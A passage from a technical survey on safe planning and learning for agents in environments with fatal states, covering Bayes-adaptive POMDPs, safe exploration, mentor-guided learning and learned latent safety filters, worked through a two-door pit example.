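If each report had a separate 50% chance of coming from either sensor, the reports would be independent and 72.5% accurate on average. A lead of five would then be enough, with a risk of 0.78%. Uncertainty about a fixed sensor is more dangerous because a poor sensor affects every report in the run.

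### Learning probabilities by counting

When a designer has no short list of candidate models, the Bayes-adaptive POMDP (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2011) can represent uncertainty about every transition and observation probability with counts. φ(s, a, s′) counts the transitions from state s to state s′ under action a, and ψ(s′, a, o) counts the times that observation o followed when action a led to s′. The starting counts represent the prior, and larger counts mean more confidence.

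The estimated probability of an event is its count divided by the total for all the alternatives. The probability that action a leads from s to s′ and produces o is therefore

[φ(s, a, s′) / Σ_x φ(s, a, x)] × [ψ(s′, a, o) / Σ_y ψ(s′, a, y)].

After the step, the two counts for what happened each increase by one.

In a POMDP, the agent doesn't see the states, so it cannot be sure which counts to increase and has to keep a separate set for each possible sequence of hidden states. In the two-door example, a "left" report is correct if the pit is on the left and wrong if it is on the right. Suppose the designer starts with counts of 17 correct reports and three wrong ones, and the agent then hears only "left" reports.

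| "Left" reports | Correct and wrong, if the pit is on the left | Correct and wrong, if the pit is on the right | Probability that the pit is on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 and 3 | 17 and 3 | 50% |
| 1 | 18 and 3 | 17 and 4 | 15% |
| 2 | 19 and 3 | 17 and 5 | 3.8% |
| 3 | 20 and 3 | 17 and 6 | 1.02% |
| 4 | 21 and 3 | 17 and 7 | 0.31% |

The agent's best single estimate of the sensor's accuracy is 85% at the start. If the sensor were known to be 85% accurate, three reports would leave a risk of 0.55%. Because the agent is unsure of the accuracy, three reports leave a risk of 1.02%, so it needs a fourth. With starting counts of 85 and 15, three reports would be enough, leaving a risk of 0.64%.

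A count of zero has the same effect as a missing transition in an ordinary model.

### Planning with samples

The counts can grow without limit, so the Bayes-adaptive model has infinitely many states. Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018), in *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, describe earlier methods as impractical for all but trivial problems. Their planner, BA-POMCP, extends the online planner POMCP. It chooses an action by repeating four steps:

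1. Draw a hidden state from the current belief, together with a set of counts.
2. Simulate a possible future from there, favouring actions that have done well in earlier simulations while still trying the others.
3. At the edge of the part of the tree explored so far, add a new node and estimate its future reward.
4. Use the result to update the average reward of each action along the path.

When planning time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average return. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* (2018) explains that the amount of computation POMCP's search needs doesn't depend on the number of states, so it can handle an infinite state space.

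For problems where the state is visible, *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) describes a planner that saves further time by drawing one complete model for each simulation. The planner doesn't have to apply Bayes' rule at every simulated step, because models that fit the evidence well are drawn more often. The paper proves that the search converges to the best policy for the prior as the number of samples grows.

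These planners maximise average reward, so they need an extra rule to limit risk. A Bayes-adaptive problem is a POMDP, so the execution-risk calculation applies without change. The fatal states are the pairs whose ordinary state is fatal. RAO* also applies in principle if the plan has a fixed number of steps, because only finitely many counts are then reachable from the starting counts.

Sampling makes a strict risk limit harder to check. If the true risk of an action is 0.58%, an estimate from 1,000 simulations has a standard error of 0.24 percentage points. With a 1% limit, the estimate would exceed the limit in a few percent of cases, and an action with a true risk slightly above 1% would often appear acceptable.

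### Allowing for a pit behind each door

The same method can include a state that a simpler model leaves out. Suppose the designer gives a 2% prior probability to pits behind both doors and 49% to each single pit. With two pits, "left" and "right" reports are equally likely. With one, the sensor is 85% accurate. After n agreeing reports, the risk of opening the other door is

(0.49 × 0.15ⁿ + 0.02 × 0.5ⁿ) / (0.49 × 0.15ⁿ + 0.02 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.49 × 0.85ⁿ).

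Three agreeing reports leave a risk of 1.36%, and four leave 0.58%. If the reports disagree, the agent needs a larger lead, because mixed reports are evidence of two pits. After five reports for one side and one for the other, the lead is also four, but the risk is 1.04%.

If its model includes the two-pit state, an agent in a two-pit room may keep listening without ever reaching the 1% limit. Two-pit rooms make up 2% of all runs, and deaths in them can make up at most 1% of all runs, so at least half of the agents in these rooms never open a door.

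The exact prior matters less than whether it is zero. An agent that gives two pits a prior probability of 0.1% needs three agreeing reports before it opens a door, and one that gives them 20% needs eight. A robust planner that includes the two-pit room among its candidate models would never open a door, since opening one is certain to be fatal in the worst case.

### How much evidence is enough?

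The table compares the requirements for a 1% limit each time the agent opens a door. The last column assumes that there is in fact one pit and that the sensor is 85% accurate.

| What the planner assumes | Evidence required | Calculated risk | Average number of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pit, 85% accurate sensor | Lead of three | 0.55% | 4 |
| One pit, sensor between 60% and 90% accurate | Lead of twelve | At most 0.76% | 17 |
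| One pit, sensor equally likely to be 60% or 85% accurate | Six reports if all agree, otherwise more | 0.96% after six | 11 |
| 85% accurate sensor, 2% chance of two pits | Four reports if all agree, otherwise more | 0.58% after four | 7 |

The main objection to robust planning is that it can make the agent too cautious to be useful. If the sensor is really 85% accurate, waiting for a lead of twelve gives an expected score of −7.3, compared with 4.2 for a lead of three. These scores count falling into the pit as 0, because the risk limit replaces the penalty. If the sensor is 60% accurate, waiting for a lead of twelve gives −16.5. Waiting forever gives −10, so a planner that maximised the worst-case score under the risk limit would never open a door.

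Better data can reduce this caution. The robust planner needs a lead of four with the 95% interval from the 100 sensor tests described earlier, and a lead of three with the narrower interval from 1,000 tests. So the lead of twelve is mostly due to how little the designer knew about the sensor.

The Bayesian agent can act sooner because its limit applies to the average risk over the models. After six agreeing reports, the risk is 0.003% if the sensor is 85% accurate and 8.1% if it is 60% accurate. The average, weighted by the updated probabilities of the two sensors, is 0.96%. An agent that has the 60% sensor is therefore far over the limit, much like an agent that opens a door at a lead of two because of a coin toss. The coin toss was unnecessary, though, whereas the Bayesian agent doesn't know which sensor it has.

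The average also depends on the prior. If nine out of ten sensors were poor instead of half, six agreeing reports would leave a risk of 4.4%. A manufacturer that had tested thousands of sensors could justify its prior. If a designer chose 50% for lack of a better number, the 0.96% would be no more reliable than that choice.

Van der Vegt and colleagues note that a prior does not affect whether a policy reaches the goal with probability one, just as the exact belief does not affect this within a single model. Robust and Bayesian planners therefore accept the same policies when the user demands zero risk and certain success, as long as every model has a prior above zero. They disagree only when the user allows some risk, because the Bayesian planner averages over models, which lets a low risk in one offset a high risk in another.

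For other limits, a middle course is to use a range of priors. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn a list of POMDPs into one POMDP with a set of possible starting beliefs, and gives algorithms that plan for the worst belief in the set. If the probability of a poor sensor could be anywhere between 30% and 70%, the worst prior is 70%, and seven agreeing reports leave a risk of 0.98%. If the set includes every prior, the worst one puts the probability of a poor sensor at 100%, and the agent again needs twelve agreeing reports.

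## Learning a domain that contains fatal states

Robust and Bayes-adaptive planners start with a set of candidate models. An agent that knows less has to learn how the domain works by acting in it, and if some actions are fatal, it may not survive to use what it learns.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two environments to show why no algorithm can safely learn every domain that contains fatal states. In the first, the agent earns a reward of 1 each time it takes action A, while action B sends it to a trap where it earns nothing forever. In the second, A and B swap roles. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart before it acts. If it chooses A with probability x, it enters the trap with probability 1 − x in the first environment and x in the second. These probabilities add up to one, so the risk is at least 50% in at least one of the environments. The agent learns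 which environment it is in after its first action, but by then it may already be trapped.

Kosoy measures the loss by regret, the difference between the best possible expected reward and the agent's own. An agent that makes its first choice at random has a regret of about 500 over 1,000 steps and about 5,000 over 10,000 steps. The usual goal in learning theory is regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps, which is impossible here. Adding a harmless action that earns nothing would let the agent avoid the trap, but an agent that always took it would miss out on the whole reward in both environments.

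The argument shows that no algorithm can do well in every environment using only its own trial and error. An agent could still learn which action is safe from an observation that arrives before the choice, as in the two-door example, or from someone who already knows. Prior knowledge can also help if it favours one of the environments. With an even prior, a Bayes-adaptive planner correctly calculates a 50% risk for either action but cannot reduce it.

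Most learning guarantees assume either that the environment has no traps or that the agent restarts after each episode, so no mistake is permanent. Kosoy notes that algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. A shield protects a learner because the designer has already specified which transitions are possible.

### Keeping a way back

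An agent may not need to know the whole environment if it can always undo what it has done. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, build safe exploration on this idea. Their agent sees its current state but is unsure of the transitions, so it holds a belief over possible MDPs. It follows an exploration policy π_o from a home state until a random recall time, then switches to a return policy π_r. The exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy satisfies

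Pr(the agent gets home after the recall) ≥ δ,

where the probability averages over the possible MDPs, the recall time and the outcomes of the agent's actions. A helicopter that learns to fly with δ = 0.98 could land safely with probability 98% whenever the experiment ends.

This rules out most dead ends, including states in which the agent can no longer act, but not every disaster, because a robot that has injured someone may still be able to return home.

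Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. The proof encodes a logical formula as a chain of states, in which the agent can leave a state only if the corresponding variable is true. Each assignment of truth values to the variables is one possible MDP. The agent can return home in at least one of these MDPs exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is a standard NP-hard problem.

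Replacing the belief with a single MDP that has the average transition probabilities can overstate the agent's chance of getting back safely. Suppose the way home crosses a ledge that is too high to climb with probability 20%. If it is too high, every attempt fails, so the agent gets home with probability 80%. In the average MDP, each attempt has a separate 80% chance of success, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get home.

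Moldovan and Abbeel correct for this by subtracting a penalty each time the agent relies on an uncertain transition. If a move has probability p of always working and otherwise never works, the penalty is 2p(1 − p) per attempt. For the ledge, this is 0.32. The expected number of attempts in the average MDP is 1/0.8 = 1.25, so the total penalty is 0.4 and the estimated chance of return is 0.6. This estimate is too low, but they prove that the corrected value is never too high, so any policy that passes the test is δ-safe. The planner first finds the return policy with the best corrected value, then the best exploration policy that meets the limit. Standard MDP methods solve both problems efficiently.

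They tested this on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it could not leave. The table shows how much the rover learned about the terrain, measured as the reduction in the entropy of its height map.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
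|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The rover without a requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the average MDP with a 98% requirement did just as badly. Caution therefore improved exploration here, although looser requirements allowed more exploration than stricter ones. The paper appears to show only one run at each level, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain. In a separate test on many random grids, the safe method also uncovered more of the map than ordinary exploration.

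The guarantee also applies to only one plan, but the published algorithm replans after every step and treats the current state as the new home. If each of 50 moves carried the full 2% risk allowed, and the risks were independent, the probability that the agent could retrace all of them would be only about 36%.

### When the agent cannot tell whether it can return

In an example from Moldovan and Abbeel, a way back certainly exists but the agent doesn't know where it is. After a first move, the way home is through one state in half of the possible MDPs and through another state in the rest. As in the corridor that ends at the two doors, the move looks safe if each possibility is checked separately, but the agent then has to guess and gets home only half the time. Their definition therefore requires one return policy for all the possible MDPs.

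Their agent can still observe its own state. If the state is hidden too, the return policy has to work from every state in the belief support, as a winning policy does, and the agent may not be able to tell when it has reached home.

The agent may also have lost the ability to return and not noticed. Suppose each rocky square has a 2% chance of breaking a rover's wheel, the rover needs the wheel to climb home, and no sensor detects the damage. After 20 rocky squares, there is a 33% chance that the wheel is broken, but the rover's readings are the same as with a working wheel. A planner that tracks its belief about the wheel's state can include this risk before the rover sets out, while one that waits for a sign of damage would let the rover continue.

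Extra evidence can make the return safer if the agent can gather it without danger. Suppose the agent in the example above could listen before choosing a way home, and each report named the right way with 85% accuracy. Waiting until one way had three more reports than the other would raise its chance of return from 50% to 99.45%. The planner would have to take these future reports into account before the agent left home.

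### Agents that try everything

An MDP or a POMDP has a fixed set of states. In a general environment, each new observation and reward may depend on the entire history of actions and observations. General environments include every POMDP, since the history determines the belief, and also environments whose rules change over time.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that eventually act optimally in every computable environment (one whose probabilities a computer program can calculate). This standard, called strong asymptotic optimality, compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, so even an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal if nothing it could do would help.

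Their theorem adds an assumption that they call No Heaven, which says that the true environment never offers close to the maximum reward forever. Then, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent either causes the event or loses the ability to cause it, with probability one. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. The proof works as follows:

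1. Suppose the agent tries some plan only ten times, although the situation in which it could try the plan keeps recurring.
2. There is another computable environment that behaves identically until the eleventh attempt and then gives the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never makes an eleventh attempt, so it sees the same history in both environments and acts the same way in both.
4. In the second environment, it therefore keeps missing the maximum reward, which contradicts the claim that it eventually acts optimally everywhere.
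5. So the agent must try every plan infinitely often. If one of the plans destroys it with probability of at least ε, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero.

With ε = 0.1%, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. In the two-door example, such an agent would eventually open the door with the pit if it kept returning to the room, even with a perfect sensor, because in some computable environment the eleventh correct warning is followed by a huge reward.

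The theorem gives no bound on when this happens. "Incapacitated" also covers some harmless cases. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a chess program that never had the means to destroy itself. A shield that permanently blocked fatal actions would also count as incapacitation, even though its designer wants that outcome. The result is most damaging to agents that have no such protection and whose designers want them to learn any environment. An agent that only has to do well on a short list of models can ignore the eleventh attempt.

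A Bayesian agent that maximises its expected reward can also stop exploring. In one of their examples, action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the prior probability that this time never comes is one half. At a discount of 0.9, trying action 1 at the start is worth at least 0.5875 on a scale where action 0 is worth 0.5, so the agent should try it. If action 1 still gives no reward at step 100, the probability that it never will is 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent should stop trying it. The agent may miss a large reward forever, but it no longer has to try everything.

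Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It holds a belief over environments and over the mentor's possible policies, and it hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from watching. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability that it hands over control shrinks to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's expected future reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's.

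Cohen and colleagues compared Mentee with three agents that explore for themselves, on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell held a permanent trap with probability 0.2. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than all three agents and more than its mentor, and it handed over control in about 7% of steps. The other agents explored until they fell into traps. Because Mentee could draw on the mentor's knowledge of the traps, the comparison shows how useful that knowledge is rather than how an agent could do without it. Mentee can also enter a fatal state while following its own plan, and Cohen and colleagues give no guarantee against this.

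### Pessimism about events without precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses that gap. Its agent collects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. This is robust planning with a set of models that changes as the agent learns.

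A pessimistic agent rarely tries anything new, so it too has a mentor. Before each step, it samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. It asks the mentor to act if the modeled mentor's expected value in that world exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

The main safety theorem concerns any event E that a program can recognise from the history and the agent's next action within set limits on time and memory. If E has never happened, then with probability of at least

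1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w(μ)),

the agent will never be the first to cause it. Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true environment μ, and c_E measures how plausible the agent initially finds a particular variant of μ. In this variant, everything happens as in μ until E occurs, and after that the reward is zero forever.

The proof works because no evidence can separate the two models before E happens. Suppose E is opening the right door, these are the only two models, and the variant starts with 1% of the true model's probability. The true model then has a probability of 99.01% and the variant 0.99%. An agent with β = 95% keeps only the true model and may open the door. With β = 99.5% it keeps both, so the worst-case value of opening the door is zero, and it either does something else or asks the mentor. Listening to more reports doesn't change these probabilities, because both models predict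 the same reports. If the mentor opens the door and rewards continue, the agent rules out the variant and may open the door itself in future.

This protects the agent from dangers that nobody thought to list as fatal states. It also discourages harmless and useful actions that have no precedent, because the theorem holds whether or not E is bad. The agent can still improve on its mentor by using familiar actions more wisely. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

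Once E has happened, the theorem no longer restricts it. This matters when the state is hidden. If the mentor has safely opened a right door in one room, opening a right door has a precedent, even though the pit may be behind the right door in the next room. A more specific event, such as opening the right door after only one report, may still lack a precedent, but if the corresponding variant is less plausible, the agent needs a higher β to avoid that event.

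β may need to be extremely close to 1. If the true environment has a prior probability of one in a million and c_E is 1%, limiting the probability of an unprecedented event to 1% requires 1 − β to be 10⁻¹⁰. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the agent starts by assigning a much higher probability to the true environment. They describe the agent as an idealisation, and it is practical to compute only if the class of models is very simple.

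### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy's own solution to the two-environment argument is to let the agent delegate an action to an advisor and observe what the advisor does. The advisor takes A in the first environment and B in the second, so the agent can learn which environment it is in from one delegation, before it has risked anything.

The general result covers a finite list of N hypotheses, each of which combines an MDP with a policy for the advisor. The agent always sees the state. The advisor must be "sane" under every hypothesis, which means two things. It never takes an action that leads to a trap, or more precisely one that lowers the best achievable long-run reward. In every state, it also takes some long-term optimal action with a probability greater than ε. The algorithm then works as follows:

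1. Give all the hypotheses the same probability.
2. At the start of each interval, draw a hypothesis according to its current probability and follow its best policy.
3. Before each action, check whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, take it, since a sane advisor takes only safe actions. Otherwise, delegate.
4. Update the probabilities after each step, and discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

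Each delegation gives the agent at least a certain amount of information on average, because the remaining hypotheses disagree about what the advisor would do. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most about ln N / (ηε), up to a constant.

With suitable settings, making the agent plan 10,000 times further ahead multiplies the bound on its total regret by 1,000 and the bound on the number of delegations by only 10. The average regret per step and the share of delegated steps therefore both shrink towards zero as it plans further ahead.

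In the fourth step, the agent may discard the true hypothesis, with probability at most η(N − 1), or about 1% for 100 hypotheses and η = 0.01%. The bound on delegations would then be about 460,000 for ε = 0.1, again up to a constant. The agent may need far fewer delegations in practice, but the bound gives little assurance if the advisor's time is expensive.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

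Real agents rarely have a finite list that contains the true model. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the list with an assumption about similarity. In each round, the agent receives an input x and either acts or asks a mentor, who then chooses the action. The payoffs are the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe in each round, and their product is the probability of surviving all the rounds.

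The analysis assumes that advice transfers between similar inputs. If the agent faces input x but uses the action that the mentor chose for input x′, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's action for x by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′. With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.2, reusing the advice adds at most two percentage points of risk. The agent never sees the payoffs and doesn't need to know L.

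Survival requires a stronger guarantee than learning theory usually provides. A learner that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds has an average error of 1%, and that average may keep falling with more rounds. But if every mistake is fatal, the agent dies at the first one. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the agent's total probability of survival to approach the mentor's, while the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help falls to zero.

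They prove that an agent that asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds cannot avoid catastrophe in general, even with the similarity assumption and a mentor who always avoids catastrophe. In the worst case, such an agent is almost certain to cause one. The agent can avoid catastrophe if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. A class is simple enough if, for example, it has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner.

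Even the class of rules of the form "brake if the distance is below some threshold" has an infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can keep choosing distances ever closer to the threshold. Plaut and colleagues therefore also cover classes with a finite VC dimension, a weaker measure of complexity, if the inputs come from distributions that are not too concentrated. These classes include threshold rules.

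In that model, an action affects only the current round unless it causes a catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to MDPs with infinitely many states, where an action can permanently change what is possible later. Their algorithm's regret and number of requests for help grow more slowly than the number of steps. They suggest this may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn a high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded and high-stakes environment without restarting.

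| Method | What the agent starts with | What the helper must do | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | A prior that includes the true environment and the mentor's policy | Explore without entering fatal states | Eventually matches the mentor's reward |
| Cohen and Hutter | The same, with a class of models that can represent each event | Avoid causing the event | Probably never causes an unprecedented event |
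| Kosoy | A finite list of MDPs with visible states | Never enter a trap, and sometimes act optimally | Low average regret and few delegations |
| Plaut and colleagues (2024) | A learnable class of mentor policies and a valid measure of similarity | Avoid catastrophe | Survival probability approaches the mentor's |

### How much the helper has to know

All four methods transfer knowledge from the helper to the agent, so the helper has to know what is dangerous, or at least act as if it did. In the two-door example, the result depends on what the helper can see.

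| Helper | Risk if the agent follows the helper |
|---|---|
| Sees the pit and opens the other door | 0 |
| Sees the pit but opens the wrong door 1% of the time | 1% |
| Hears the same reports as the agent and opens at a lead of three | 0.55% |
| Hears the same reports and accepts no risk | 0, but never finishes |

If the hypotheses are the two positions of the pit, only the first helper meets both of Kosoy's conditions. The second and third sometimes enter the trap, and the fourth never takes the action that an agent who knew the pit's position would take. So asking for help cannot remove the risk from hidden state when the helper has no better sensor than the agent.

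In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the mentor's choice depends only on input that the agent also receives, so the similarity assumption can fail if the mentor sees more than the agent. For example, if only the mentor can see the pit, the safe door may be on the right in one room and on the left in the next, even though the agent receives the same input in both. No measure of distance between inputs can separate the two cases, so the designer would have to add the mentor's extra information to the agent's input.

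A small risk in the mentor's policy also weakens a guarantee that compares the agent with the mentor. A mentor with a 0.55% risk of dying in each room has only about a 0.4% chance of surviving 1,000 rooms, so an agent that died in the first room would fall short of the mentor's survival probability by only about 0.4 percentage points. Plaut and colleagues also prove a bound on the difference between the mentor's and the agent's total payoffs, which does not have this weakness.

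Having the helper act is safer than having it watch and intervene. Cohen and colleagues argue that a helper might never stumble into a complicated sequence of dangerous actions, yet fail to recognise the danger when the agent begins one. But the helper has to be available in time. Moldovan and Abbeel note that signals between Earth and the Mars Science Laboratory take 16.6 minutes, during which the rover can travel about 20 metres. The rover could stop and wait at each doubtful slope, but a helicopter in mid-air could not.

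### Danger estimates learned from data

An agent can learn from recorded failures instead of relying on a helper during the run. Intrinsic fear, a method from 2016, trained a neural network to predict whether a catastrophe was close and subtracted the network's estimate from the agent's reward. ConstrainedZero learns failure probabilities from simulated runs. Both need examples of failure, as Geibel and Wysotzki's agent did.

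More recent methods learn a safety filter directly from camera images. They use a world model, a neural network that compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how actions change it. As *AnySafe* (2025) describes the approach, a latent safety filter has these parts:

1. An encoder turns the observation o into a latent state z.
2. A dynamics model f predicts the next latent state from z and the action.
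3. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on labelled examples, is negative or zero if z represents a failure and positive otherwise.
4. A reachability calculation finds the states from which failure is avoidable.

Without discounting, the last part solves

V(z) = min( ℓ(z), max_a V(f(z, a)) ).

V(z) is the lowest safety score the agent will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from z onwards. If V is positive, the model predicts that the agent can avoid failure indefinitely. During a run, the filter uses the agent's ordinary policy if the predicted next state has a positive V, and a fallback policy otherwise. This resembles Schmalz and Jain's method of working backwards from the fail states, but the states, transitions and labels come from learned networks.

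In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) tested such a filter on a problem small enough to solve exactly. They chose 250 starting states from which the exact controller could guarantee safety. The policy learned from images stayed safe when started in 240 of them (96%). A policy learned in the same way from the true state stayed safe in 246, so most of the failures seem to come from the learned world model.

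This is a good result for a filter that received only images, but it does not guarantee safety. The filter failed in ten cases, and a safe policy existed in all of them. Its performance also depends on the training data. In another test, Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on data in which the robot only went straight or turned left. The data included no right turns, so the model's predictions about them are extrapolations. This gap is similar to a transition missing from a partial model.

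### When the latent state omits the danger

Latent filters make a strong assumption about observability. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), which develops a smoother kind of filter, assumes that the current observation is enough to identify a failure, such as a bag's contents having spilled onto a table. That is often reasonable for a failure that has already happened, but a filter can prevent one only if the latent state also contains whatever determines which actions lead to it.

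*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) examines what happens when the latent state lacks a variable that determines safety. It covers filters with a learned fallback policy and filters that check a fixed backup plan by simulating it in the world model. Its experiments show that omitting such a variable can produce unsafe policies. This is to be expected, because both kinds of filter evaluate safety from the latent state, so they evaluate two situations with the same latent state identically, even if only one is safe.

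The two-door example shows how such an estimate can be wrong even with plenty of data. Suppose a designer records many runs of an agent that opens a door at a lead of three, and trains a filter whose latent state stores only the latest report. In these data, opening the door favoured by the latest report is fatal 0.55% of the time, and the filter learns this as the risk. If the filter is then used to protect an agent that opens a door after one report, it still estimates 0.55% and allows the action, although the true risk is 15%. The first agent was safer because it used earlier reports, which the filter's latent state omits. More data from that agent would not correct the estimate. A latent state that stored the lead would distinguish the two cases, but the filter would still need data from agents that opened doors at smaller leads.

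An encoder can also discard information that the sensor captured. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) studies a robot that knows its own position and speed but can detect an obstacle only in the camera image. A safety filter can react to the obstacle only if the encoder keeps information about it. The paper compares three latent states: one from a world model trained without safety labels, one from a world model trained jointly with them, and one of just 20 numbers from a separate encoder trained only on safety labels.

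The paper divides each latent state into cells to measure how well it separates hazardous transitions from safe ones. In the first two latent states, almost every safe transition shares a cell with a hazardous one, while in the third, fewer than half do. A filter that has to stop the hazards in a mixed cell must also stop the safe actions there, just as a shield blocks an action if it is fatal in any state of the support.

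The paper then calibrates the three filters so that each misses about the same chosen fraction δ of hazards. At the main setting, the filter with the separate encoder refuses about half as many safe actions as the other two. It also refuses the fewest at the other settings, except at δ = 0.2, where all three are equal. So a latent state that predicts the world well may be poor for judging safety, and a small encoder trained for that purpose can do better.

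Calibration limits the share of hazards that the filter misses, not the risk of a whole run. If a filter misses 5% of hazards and the agent's policy proposes 20 hazardous actions in a run, the probability that at least one gets through is 64%, assuming independent misses. The separate encoder also helps only because the obstacle is visible in the image. If the camera cannot capture the obstacle, no encoder will recover it, and the robot needs another sensor, a memory of earlier observations or a safe way to look more closely.
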